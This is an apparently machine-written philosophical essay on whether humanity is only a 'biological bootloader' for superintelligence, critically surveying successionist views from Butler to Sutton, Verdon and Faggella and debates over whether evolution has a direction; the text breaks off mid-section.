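# Human Meaning and Purpose if Humanity Is Only a Means to Greater Intelligence

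## What would it mean for humanity to be only a means?

Some writers hold that humanity matters chiefly because it will bring about a greater intelligence, probably an artificial one, that can carry value further than people can. If they are right, many of the stories from which people have drawn meaning are in doubt, because religious, humanist and progressive stories all seem to treat human beings as more than a stage on the way to something else.

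A much-repeated image for this idea comes from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) reports that he wrote on Twitter on 3 August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable", and he meant the post as a warning. A superintelligence here is a mind that outdoes any human at every cognitive task. On 2 April 2025 he no longer expressed that hope, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". Arena's *The Silicon Man* sets the two posts side by side. By early October 2026 he had gone further, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", according to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help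 AI supplant life* (2026).

A bootloader is a small piece of software. The GNU Project, which develops one called GRUB, describes it as the first program that runs when a computer starts. It loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and transfers control to it. The bootloader is then no longer active, and most people use a computer for years without thinking about it. Arena points out that the computer doesn't necessarily delete it. It usually stays in storage and runs again at the next start.

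That last detail fits another role Musk has imagined for people. In an interview quoted in China Heritage's *Contra Trump*, he predicted that less than 1% of all intelligence would eventually be biological, and suggested that this remnant could be "a backstop", since silicon circuit boards do badly in the elements. A backstop would be useful for longer than a bootloader, but it would still exist for the sake of something else.

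### Three claims in one image

The bootloader image makes it easy to confuse three claims. The causal claim is that humans will bring about a greater intelligence. The teleological claim (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) is that this is what humans are for. The evaluative claim is that humans have no worth beyond this, and it is the only one of the three that makes humanity *only* a means.

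Musk's posts seem to shift between these. In 2014 the word "just" hinted at the evaluative claim, which he hoped was false. The 2025 post drops "just" and can be read as a bare forecast. In the 2026 post he seems to assume the teleological claim, because a "success condition" is a test of whether a thing has done its job, and only a thing with a job can have one. Mother Jones reads that post more harshly, as saying that humanity fulfills a cosmic purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone, and connects it with successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial minds to take humanity's place. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk kept pointing to the risks of AI while he recast his old warning. And in a podcast interview covered by Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare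 despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he says he wants a future in which humanity and AI both develop. Nothing here commits him to the evaluative claim, and a few short posts probably can't settle what he believes.

Arena's essay is the clearest example of inferring a purpose from a cause. Arena argues that if Musk is right that humanity is a bootloader, then creating a superintelligence would be "our primary purpose as a species" and the reason humans exist at all. But even if humans do bring about a superintelligence, it doesn't follow that doing so is their purpose or the reason they exist.

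Suppose a mother has a daughter who grows up to be a far better mathematician than she is. The causal claim is true of the mother, because without her there would be no daughter and no theorems. But it doesn't follow that her purpose was to produce theorems. She had plans before the birth that had nothing to do with mathematics, and nobody gave her the task. It also doesn't follow that the theorems are all she is worth. If she died a week after her daughter left for university, her part in the causal story would be complete, but her friends would still think that something of value had been lost.

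Even if the teleological claim is true, the evaluative claim may be false. Some couples have conceived a child partly so that the child could donate cells to a sick brother or sister. That child was literally created for a purpose, but parents who lost interest in the child after the transplant would be making a dreadful mistake. The evaluative claim also doesn't depend on the teleological one. A tree that falls across a stream has no purpose, yet walkers may value it only as a bridge. So a successionist could give up the idea of cosmic purpose and still hold that humans are worth no more than their output.

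Arena offers a gentler comparison. People "bootload" for one another all the time, as when immigrants came through Ellis Island and left their old cultures behind to give their children a better life. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks preparing the way for others is degrading in itself. But it fails as comfort about the evaluative claim, because the immigrants' lives also had worth of their own, which is partly why their sacrifice moves people.

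### Value, meaning and centrality

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it helps to bring about. An umbrella has instrumental value on a wet day because it keeps someone dry. Final value, which writers on AI often call "terminal value", is the value a thing has for its own sake. An evening with an old friend has final value because it is worth having even if it leads to nothing else. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has because of its own nature, apart from its relations to other things. The pleasantness of a warm bath is a plausible example, since the feeling would be just as good whoever ran the water.

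Final value and intrinsic value often go together, but something can have the first without the second. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring for its own sake and not care about a perfect copy. The ring then has final value, but that value comes from its relation to the person who wore it, not from the ring's own nature.

A thing can have both final and instrumental value, and people usually do. A passenger who uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work does the driver no wrong. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, objected to using a person *merely* as a means, without also treating that person as an end.

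"Meaning" also has two senses here. Meaning in life is what makes an individual's life worthwhile or significant beyond being pleasant or morally good. A teacher may find it in forty years of teaching, even though many of the days were dull. Cosmic meaning is the significance that humanity, or a single life, has from the point of view of the universe as a whole. A camper is asking about cosmic meaning when she looks up at the stars and wonders whether it would matter to anything out there if the Earth had never formed. She may still find plenty of meaning in life in her marriage and her job.

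Human centrality, the belief that humans have a special place in the order or history of the world, comes in three versions:

- Uniqueness: humans are the only beings of their kind. At Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, Musk said people should assume that life and consciousness are extremely rare and "it might only be us".
- Supremacy: humans stand highest, in intelligence or power or worth. On Earth they do hold the most power at present, and a superintelligence would presumably end that.
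- Being the one for whose sake things happen: the world, or history, is arranged for human good.

The bootloader view threatens these three ideas to different degrees. It can leave human uniqueness intact and even give it significance, since Arena argues that only humans have the ability, and are in the right time and place, to create the greater minds. It implies that human supremacy will end. It directly contradicts only the belief that things happen for humanity's sake. Arena observes that in most religious origin stories, a supernatural force has a central role in mind for humanity. A bootloader also has a central role, since nothing starts without it, but a process can depend on someone without being for their benefit. A person who mourns the loss of "our special place" could therefore be mourning any of the three.

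### The argument for a loss of meaning

The worry can now go into steps:

1. Intelligence has a course that matters. It has grown from microbes through apes to humans, and it will go on growing past them.
2. Humans serve that course by building the next stage.
3. The worth of humans lies wholly in that service.
4. The stories that give human lives meaning need humans to be an end.
5. So those stories are false, and the meaning goes with them.

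Step 1 assumes that intelligence tends to increase and won't stop at the human level, and that this increase is good. The first claim is factual. The second is a value judgment, which the size of the increase's effects can't justify. Arena calls the creation of digital intelligence the most important act humans will ever take "in terms of cosmic-scale impact", and notes that even people who expect AI to kill everyone think it would fill the cosmos with something. But an asteroid strike also has a large impact, so the course of intelligence matters only if what fills the cosmos is worth having.

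Step 2 depends on what "serve" means. If it means only that humans will build the next stage, the step is a forecast. If it means that building the next stage is humanity's function, something must have given humanity that function. Arena appeals to evolution, comparing humanity to a finch's curved beak, whose purpose is to crack nuts although nobody designed it. But finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive, whereas no earlier humans left more descendants by building a superintelligence. The forecast is enough for the argument, though, because the damaging claim comes in step 3.

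For step 3 to hold, nothing in human life can have final value, including friendship, pleasure and understanding. This very strong claim is hard to reconcile with step 1. Anyone who says that greater intelligence matters presumably has a reason, perhaps that it will be conscious, understand the universe or create beautiful things. Humans already do all of this on a small scale. At Davos, Musk said he wanted to make sure that "the light of consciousness is not extinguished", and if consciousness is worth preserving for its own sake, then so, to some degree, is the consciousness of people now alive. A defender of step 3 could answer that only minds above some threshold count, but would then have to explain why the threshold falls just above humans. It would be easier to argue that human worth is real but tiny compared with that of greater intelligence, but this would concede that humans are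 not merely a means.

Step 4 may be true of some stories and false of others. A story in which people exist to serve God already assigns them a purpose they did not choose, so a defense of step 4 would have to show that the story also depends on people mattering apart from that purpose.

Step 5 then follows only if people have no other source of meaning, a premise the list leaves out. This premise conflates the two kinds of meaning distinguished above. If a story about humanity's place in the universe were false, a cosmic meaning would be lost, but the teacher's forty years would lose their meaning only if meaning in life depends on cosmic meaning. Although Arena favours a single purpose for the species, it expects individuals to go on finding diverse sources of meaning in their own lives. People who have built their lives around one of these stories could still lose a great deal, so the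 argument may hold for them but not for others.

### Being only useful and being useless

A different fear about AI and meaning gets more attention, which is that machines will one day do all work better than people. The philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread at this thought in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He sets aside the possibility that AI kills everyone and asks about the good outcome, a "post-instrumental" world in which machines meet every important need and people have nothing necessary left to do.

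Lederman considers two reasons for dread. The first is that discovery would end, because nobody can be first to find what a machine has already found. He concludes that this matters less than he grew up believing. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was worse for it, because what mattered was the suffering he relieved. On this view, discovery has mainly instrumental value, although Lederman allows that understanding some truths may be good in itself, whoever discovers them first.

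Service is the harder case, because Lederman thinks that work which meets other people's needs is good in itself, so its disappearance would be a real loss. But he denies that it would be a loss overall. Much actual work is miserable, and he finds it strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero. Love, friendship, art, freely chosen projects and the shaping of one's own character would remain. He compares his grief to what people in an Italian valley may feel as their local dialects die out, which they can mourn without wanting the old poverty back. One reader objected in the comments that most people can't find meaning in games when nothing needs doing. Lederman replied that academics, who love their jobs, may well be worse at this than everyone else.

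In Lederman's world, humans have lost their instrumental value but kept their final value. Machines work for them, and the purpose of the arrangement is for human lives to go well. The bootloader view, with step 3 included, reverses this. Humans are extremely useful for a while, but their lives going well doesn't matter for its own sake. The two views therefore raise different fears, and reassurance about one doesn't carry over to the other. Hearing that humanity has a vital job to do may help someone who dreads being useless, but not someone who dreads being worth no more than the job.

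The two fears do coincide once the job is over. A bootloader that has handed over control is also useless, and if its usefulness was its only value, it now has none. Lederman can console people in a world without work because he thinks love and friendship are worth having for their own sake. Anyone who accepts step 3 has to reject that consolation.

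## Who says humans are a stage on the way to greater intelligence?

Hardly anyone has claimed in print that human worth lies wholly in serving a greater intelligence (step 3). The writers usually linked with this claim predict that machines will overtake people, but they disagree about whether that would be good, whether anyone should speed it up and whether people will still exist afterwards. Several of them barely discuss what humans are worth.

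### The early forecasts

The idea is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler wrote it. He was an Englishman who spent four years in the colony and, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving.

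Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. He argued that all machines developed from the lever, with their usefulness to people playing the role of natural selection. The watch, for example, developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as rulers of the earth, and he expected them to be more powerful than people and also better, with no jealousy, avarice or guilt.

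In this forecast, humans survive and become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", probably living more comfortably than before. Butler reasoned that machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. That protects people only while the dependence lasts, and he admitted that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, because people would like them to. He ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. The letter is probably at least half a joke, since that war would have to include levers and pocket watches. But taken as written, it predicts the handover and recommends against it, so Butler makes only the causal claim of the three described earlier.

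Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much happier about the forecast. His book *Mind Children* (1988) is named after his term for future intelligent machines, which he regarded as humanity's offspring. In a passage quoted by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people because the machines will be "ourselves in more potent form". Parents usually hope their children will outlive and outdo them, so if the machines are our children, being outdone is a kind of success. Like the mathematician's mother, a parent can be outdone without losing any worth. Moravec also thought people might themselves move into machines, and his book describes a robot surgeon who copies a brain into a computer layer by layer.

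The British scientist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and the Earth together regulate the conditions for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted an age of electronic beings that would think thousands of times faster than people and understand the cosmos better. He called these beings cyborgs. As in Butler's account, humans would be safe because they were useful. Lovelock expected the cyborgs to keep humans and other organisms around because cyborgs would also need a cool planet, and life helps to keep it cool.

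### Page, Sutton and Verdon

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing with his view that people should let digital minds take over, according to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Someone who objects to it would ordinarily count human interests equally with those of other minds, not disregard them. The exchange is known from other people's retelling, so it is weak evidence of Page's views.

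In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, divided the history of the universe into four great stages: stars, planets, life and now designed entities. He is interested in the change from replication to design. People can already make new intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how those children's minds work. They could understand and deliberately alter minds they had designed, and those minds could design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this change, and that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or to be horrified that "they're not us".

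Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle much. The Nazis were human, and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. This seems right, and it is a problem for Moravec too. Sutton answered that most people already have little control over the world, that humanity's record is poor enough that he is open to change, and that people would do better to work on their own lives than to dictate the future. He added that any change should be voluntary.

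That condition is easy to miss in his other statements. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* (2026) describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", in which case people should embrace it with courage and pride. But inevitability alone is not a reason for pride, since death is inevitable too. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" at an event in Singapore, although he thought superintelligent agents were several decades away.

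Sutton gave his most worrying answer when the writer David A. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses Price's Wall Street Journal essay on the "cheerful apocalyptics" of AI. In the excerpt that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, Sutton's reply begins, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Accepting extermination would be hard to reconcile with his condition that the change be voluntary. But the remark about DNA doesn't by itself commit him to accepting it, because someone can think that no molecule is sacred and still think it would be terrible to kill the people who carry it.

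Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. In the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author called bayeslord say they want to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a thermodynamic bias toward smarter civilizations that capture more energy. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Samuel takes this to mean that people should speed up AI even at humanity's expense. The statement itself is weaker, since someone can be indifferent to what minds are made of without believing that anyone may be sacrificed. But that indifference, combined with the goal of developing AI as fast as possible, gives biological people little protection.

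Verdon goes further when speaking for himself than when speaking for the movement. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a mostly approving essay, quotes a passage that describes him as a post-humanist and says that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" must move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars. The phrase pairs consciousness with intelligence, but a machine could perhaps be intelligent without being conscious. Verdon and bayeslord expect this problem to solve itself, because they think unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. If they are wrong, following the will of the universe could fill the galaxy with unconscious intelligence.

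It is unclear how many e/acc supporters accept any of this. Samuel mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", that Garry Tan of the startup accelerator Y Combinator put "e/acc" in his social media bio, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". These are signs of enthusiasm for speed. In a passage of his manifesto that Kulveit quotes for its celebration of power, Andreessen writes that people will always be "the masters of technology", which is close to the opposite of successionism.

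### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, thinks only some AIs should inherit the world. He wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", which he has described as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and consequently more moral value. The claim that these abilities bring more moral value needs an argument, because a cockroach may be better than a child at surviving, and a chess program is better at chess, but neither matters more than the child.

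Faggella gave a better reason at an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, which Samuel attended for Vox at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that carries it now. AI might carry the flame much further and experience bliss that no human can imagine. If so, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with those that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

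But a torch can light another one and keep burning. Even if AI would carry the flame better, Faggella needs another reason for humans to stop carrying it, perhaps that they would use up resources the successor could use better. The metaphor also treats people only as the torch, when they are already conscious and so are part of the flame too.

The audience applauded loudly. Samuel, who was let in on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape US AI policy. One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, dissented, saying he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming.

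Over drinks, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then control its own evolution and theirs. He said only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. He said the human spirit would live on in some sense because AIs learned from human text, and "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it". The biologist hopes that some people will become the next stage, while the researcher would accept a next stage that had only learned from what people wrote.

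Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The symposium is weak evidence for that, because one of the view's main advocates organised it, its guests were invited, and some people from AI labs may have gone out of curiosity. Samuel also notes that not everyone accepted the successionist label. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* cites the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people working in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out people. His account is worth taking seriously, but it is another anecdote from a critic.

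### The positions side by side

| Author | Handover predicted or recommended? | Do humans keep final value? | May humans die out? | End served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butler | Predicted, and opposed | Apparently yes, since he writes as a "well-wisher of his species" | Not while machines need people to reproduce | None that he endorses |
| Moravec | Predicted and welcomed | Not denied; machines continue what is valuable in people | Apparently yes, without much alarm | Humanity's "mind children" |
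| Lovelock | Predicted, mostly welcomed | Not denied; people matter less as thinkers | Not soon, because cyborgs also need a cool planet | Understanding of the cosmos |
| Page | Recommended, by others' account | Unclear | Unclear | Digital minds |
| Sutton | Both | Partly, since change should be voluntary | Unclear; human DNA isn't sacred | Designed intelligence |
| Verdon | Both | Not denied, but biology has no special claim | Not ruled out | Growth of intelligence, energy use and consciousness |
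| Faggella | Recommended, if the successor is worthy | Some, but far less than the successor | Yes, if the successor is worthy | Consciousness and moral value |

Nobody in the table clearly says that humans have no final value, though Faggella and Verdon probably come closest. The more common position is the weaker one from the previous section, that human worth is real but small compared with what could follow.

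The last column matters because a future that is best for intelligence could be worthless for consciousness, and one that captures the most energy might be bad for both. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession*, one commenter draws a related distinction between two kinds of successionists. Some want to maximize a single quantity, such as entropy or a formal measure of intelligence. The commenter thinks something has gone wrong if the mathematics ranks a uniform gas cloud or a giant random matrix highest. Others might simply prefer a particular successor because it is compassionate and intelligent. The commenter's example is replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. That would be crazy, because the copies couldn't keep themselves running, but the commenter can imagine people wanting it for some much later model. An argument against maximizing a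 single quantity wouldn't apply to this second kind of successionism.

Kulveit also points out that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, but then rely on a much bolder claim, that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Faggella avoids this mistake as long as he holds to his condition that the successor be worthy, whereas Sutton's claim of an "unalloyed good" includes no such condition.

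### Replacing humans or becoming something else

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideologies, objects to the term "AI successionism". In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the term suggests only a few people in Silicon Valley want humanity replaced, when the wish is much more widespread. Torres traces this wish to what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements. Torres says most people in these movements want posthumans to take over from biological humans but reject AI successionism.

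Transhumanists and AI successionists differ over where the successors come from. Transhumanists want to change people through technology, by slowing ageing, enhancing minds or uploading them to computers, so that the posthumans are transformed versions of people alive today. AI successionists are content with machines built from scratch, which Torres compares to an invasive species let loose on an island. The difference matters a great deal to a person wondering about her own place in the future, because only transhumanists offer her a way to become one of the greater minds rather than just know that they will exist.

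Uploading may not give people the survival that transhumanists offer. Tech Policy Press argues that it can't preserve anyone, because an uploaded person could be in two places at once and a self can't be duplicated in that way. If that is right, the upload is someone new, and the transhumanist has built a successor after all. Transhumanists would dispute this, and the answer depends on the old philosophical question of what makes someone the same person over time.

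Torres describes a two-step programme of first creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. People can accept the first step and reject the second, which Torres calls the coexistence view. But Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible. Once posthumans ran the world, they would have little reason to keep ordinary humans around, because humans would be useless to them and would use up resources that posthumans could use for other things.

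This is a serious worry about what would happen, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone wants. Torres's examples include Altman, who thinks people will have to merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitized, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" while warning of the risks. Neither statement says that humans should be replaced, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Torres also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asking whether people might be "too sad in some ways" to keep around. This fits the charge better, because it suggests a moral reason for ending biological humanity. But if someone favours coexistence and turns out to be wrong about its chances, it would be unfair to treat the outcome as their goal.

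Torres's prediction also assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. Humans often look after people and animals that are of no use to them, and posthumans might do the same if they inherited the better parts of human morality, though nobody knows whether they would.

The word "handoverism" adds to the confusion because it refers to planning to let AIs take charge, which someone could favour purely because AIs might look after people better than people do. Humans would then lose supremacy, but things would still be done for their sake. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* discusses an Axios story in which unnamed sources said it was a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied that he doesn't believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it is "absurd" to suggest he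 does. *Being Against Handoverism* adds that the complaint largely echoes a line from OpenAI, a direct rival of Anthropic. Even if the story is accurate, it concerns who should govern, and people could lose that role without being worth any less.

### Why the view appeals

Kulveit asks why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. He starts from a theory that the brain constantly tries to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it perceives. Conflicts among a person's own beliefs are uncomfortable for a similar reason, and ideas that relieve the discomfort tend to catch on. These ideas can arise without anyone designing them, because people recombine old ideas and repeat the combinations that bring relief.

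Work on AI produces plenty of this discomfort. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to be the heroes of their own stories. Kulveit calls this the builder's dilemma. He also describes sadness at becoming obsolete as machines overtake people in the things they are proud of, the dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and a well-earned habit of assuming that progress is good. A successionist can answer all of these at once by seeing the builder as a hero who brings a better being into the world, obsolescence as a reason for parental pride, and extinction as the next stage. This view draws on existing attitudes and ideas, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, and Moravec's description of machines as our children.

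Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to AI development, and that is where Samuel found her symposium guests. But people who think about AI all day are more likely to hold any unusual view about it, so this doesn't confirm much. Kulveit also grants that most builders relieve the tension in other ways, such as by saying that it is better if the good guys get there first. His theory is therefore better at explaining why some comforting story would spread than why a given person would choose this one. It doesn't fit Butler at all, because he forecast the succession without building anything and then told everyone to fight it.

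One commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, since people who fear AI also get to be heroes. Another strongly disagreed, calling the essay a brilliant analysis of how people in the industry come to want humanity replaced. Kulveit replied to the first commenter that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas of doom, and accepted that he could have used several examples.

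The first commenter is right that the appeal of a belief doesn't refute it. A man may believe his daughter is a fine pianist because he loves her, and still be right. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, although he thinks it both false and dangerous, and he puts a few direct counterarguments in an appendix. His account can reasonably reduce the weight we give to how many people accept successionism. If many AI researchers say they are at peace with being replaced, and that attitude also lets them go on with their work, then their number is rather weak evidence for an outsider that they are right.

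## Does the growth of intelligence have a purpose?

The view that humans serve the growth of intelligence depends on that growth being more than something that just happened. Writers who see a purpose in it often switch between four ideas without noticing.

A trend is a change over some period, such as a thirty-year rise in a town's house prices. A direction is a bias in the process itself that makes each step more likely to go one way than another, as water tends to run downhill. A function is what something is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. A goal is what an agent is trying to achieve, such as reaching the top of a hill. A river has a direction and usually reaches the sea, but reaching the sea is neither its function nor its goal.

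The intelligence of the cleverest creature alive has clearly risen over Earth's history, but that of the typical creature has risen much less, because most living things are still microbes.

### Teilhard's axis of evolution

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, thought evolution had a direction and a destination. His best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, came out in 1955, after his death. His shorter essay *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization* sets out the argument as a chain of "theorems".

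Teilhard starts with matter, which groups itself into nuclei, then atoms, molecules and cells, each more complex than the last. He sees life as the same process at a higher level. Very complex matter becomes conscious, so the degree of consciousness shows how far evolution has come. Human thought has come furthest because people can place themselves in a past, a present and a future. The process continues in society, where people are joining into a planet-wide layer of thought, the "noosphere". Teilhard believed the noosphere will converge on a single centre that takes in every thinking individual, which he called the Omega Point. *The Cosmo-Mystic* quotes his description of an "ultimate centre of personality and consciousness", which he identified with Christ.

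One objection is that life is so rare in the universe that it looks like an accident. Teilhard replies that a higher form of matter would be rare, because it needs special conditions. That is fair, but a rare disease may need special conditions too, so rarity doesn't tell us whether something is an accident or the purpose of the process.

The biologist Peter Medawar attacked *The Phenomenon of Man* in a 1961 review. Much of the review is about the book's style, but his best objection is to how Teilhard finds a direction in evolution. Medawar argues that Teilhard sees a trend towards more complex nervous systems only because he leaves out the lines of descent that don't show it. Plants, for example, are excluded because they have no nervous system. The same method could show that evolution moves towards flowers, if we counted only the lines of descent in which flowers developed.

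Medawar grants that evolution often brings more order. A fertilised human egg, for example, carries richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. But he sees no reason to treat the amount of information in those instructions as an amount of consciousness. He concludes that no scientific evidence supports a main track, or "privileged axis", in evolution.

Teilhard comes close to conceding this. He accepts that animal minds diverge, with as many kinds of consciousness as there are forms of life, and that we can't trace a direction through them unless we decide to give reflective thought a unique value. At the end he admits that each theorem is "a kind of choice". He defends the choices by saying that they fit together and that, once we make them, "everything makes sense". But then he has assumed the value of thought, so the direction he finds can't also be evidence for it.

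Even if Teilhard were right, intelligence would not leave humans behind, because in his account individual minds join Omega and remain themselves. Medawar found this hard to believe, but it is a much kinder ending for humans than being only a bootloader for greater intelligence.

### Would intelligence evolve again?

Medawar's objection leaves open a narrower question that biologists can investigate. If life on Earth started again, would anything like human intelligence appear?

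The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought it very unlikely that the growth of intelligence has a purpose. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he discussed the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed a little over 500 million years old that preserves many strange animals whose lines died out. He argued that nobody looking at these animals at the time could have picked the survivors, and that evolution would turn out differently if we, in his phrase, replayed life's tape. One small swimmer, *Pikaia*, seemed to be close to the ancestry of animals with backbones. If its kind had also died out, there might have been no fish, apes or people.

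In *Full House* (1996), he explained the trend towards complexity by comparing it to a drunk man leaving a bar, with a wall on one side of him and a gutter some way off on the other. The man staggers at random, but he can't go through the wall, so sooner or later he ends up in the gutter. Life similarly began about as simple as it could be, and its forms could spread only towards greater complexity. The maximum complexity of life therefore rises over time even if no step is biased towards complexity, which makes this a trend without a direction in the terms used above.

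Simon Conway Morris, who had also studied the Burgess Shale fossils, drew the opposite lesson. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lines of descent evolve similar solutions to the same problem. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, although their common ancestor did not. Dolphins, crows and apes also evolved their intelligence separately. If different lines keep evolving the same traits, it might not matter which Burgess animals survived, because some other line would eventually have become intelligent.

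The evidence seems to support Conway Morris about moderate intelligence, which has evolved several times, but much less about the kind that builds computers, which has evolved once. We can't estimate how likely that was from one case, especially since we could only exist to study the question if it had happened. All the examples also come from one planet, and distantly related animals share old genes that may make them more likely to evolve in similar ways.

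If Gould is right, there was no course leading to us, and the growth of intelligence up to now was partly luck. But luck doesn't make intelligence worthless, just as a marriage is no worse because the couple met when one of them missed a train. If Conway Morris is right, evolution has something like a direction, but he would need another argument to show that intelligence is its purpose. Convergence also makes humans less important as a bootloader, because other creatures could have done the job. Gould's view is therefore probably the better support for the idea that people were indispensable to the growth of intelligence.

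### The "will of the universe"

Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, looks for a direction in physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he co-wrote, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. It treats evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation, intelligence as a faster form of the same process, and capitalism as a form of intelligence. It concludes that people should help the process along.

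England's work builds on that of the chemist Ilya Prigogine. As the Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *Fuel Cuts, Part 2* explains, Prigogine held that when an energy source pushes a system far from equilibrium, its particles tend to organise themselves into structures that shed more energy. England approached this through a result in statistical physics. Suppose a small system follows some path from one state to another and gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T. Then

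P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. P(reverse) is the probability that the system retraces the path when the outside driving runs backwards. If the process gives off heat worth ten times kT, it is about 22,000 times likelier to happen than to undo itself. A structure that formed while giving off a lot of heat is therefore unlikely to fall apart by the route that made it. This is why the *Notes* can say that the universe "exponentially favors" some futures.

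But the formula compares a change with its own reversal, while Verdon needs to compare one future with all the others, which requires more conditions. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) states that an outcome with a history of more reliable dissipation is more likely when the outcomes compared have similar energy levels and are similarly easy to reach. The paper cites simulations that support this. But a candle flame also dissipates energy very well without being intelligent, and the paper says it remains an open question what distinguishes living, intelligent systems from other stable structures that dissipate energy.

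England was cautious as well. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces Verdon's claim to England's paper *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. A commenter on the essay quotes a 2015 paper in which England says that dissipative adaptation should by now seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because rare histories that dissipate much less energy than average can upset the calculation.

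The *Notes* also switch from entropy to utility, which is a very different thing. They introduce the principle by describing matter that captures free energy, the energy available to do work, and converts it "to more entropy", which is roughly disorder. Later, when they discuss the "will of the universe", civilizations convert free energy "to utility". If the aim were more entropy, a black hole would achieve it better than any civilization, because it has far more entropy than the same matter would have as a planet full of people. If the aim is utility, meaning things that are useful to someone, the physics no longer supports that aim.

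### What a beak is for

In her Arena essay on the bootloader, Ginevra Davis gives two reasons for saying that a finch's beak is for cracking nuts. The need to crack nuts explains why such beaks exist, and cracking nuts is most of what finches do with them. She thinks humans may be for building superintelligence in the same way.

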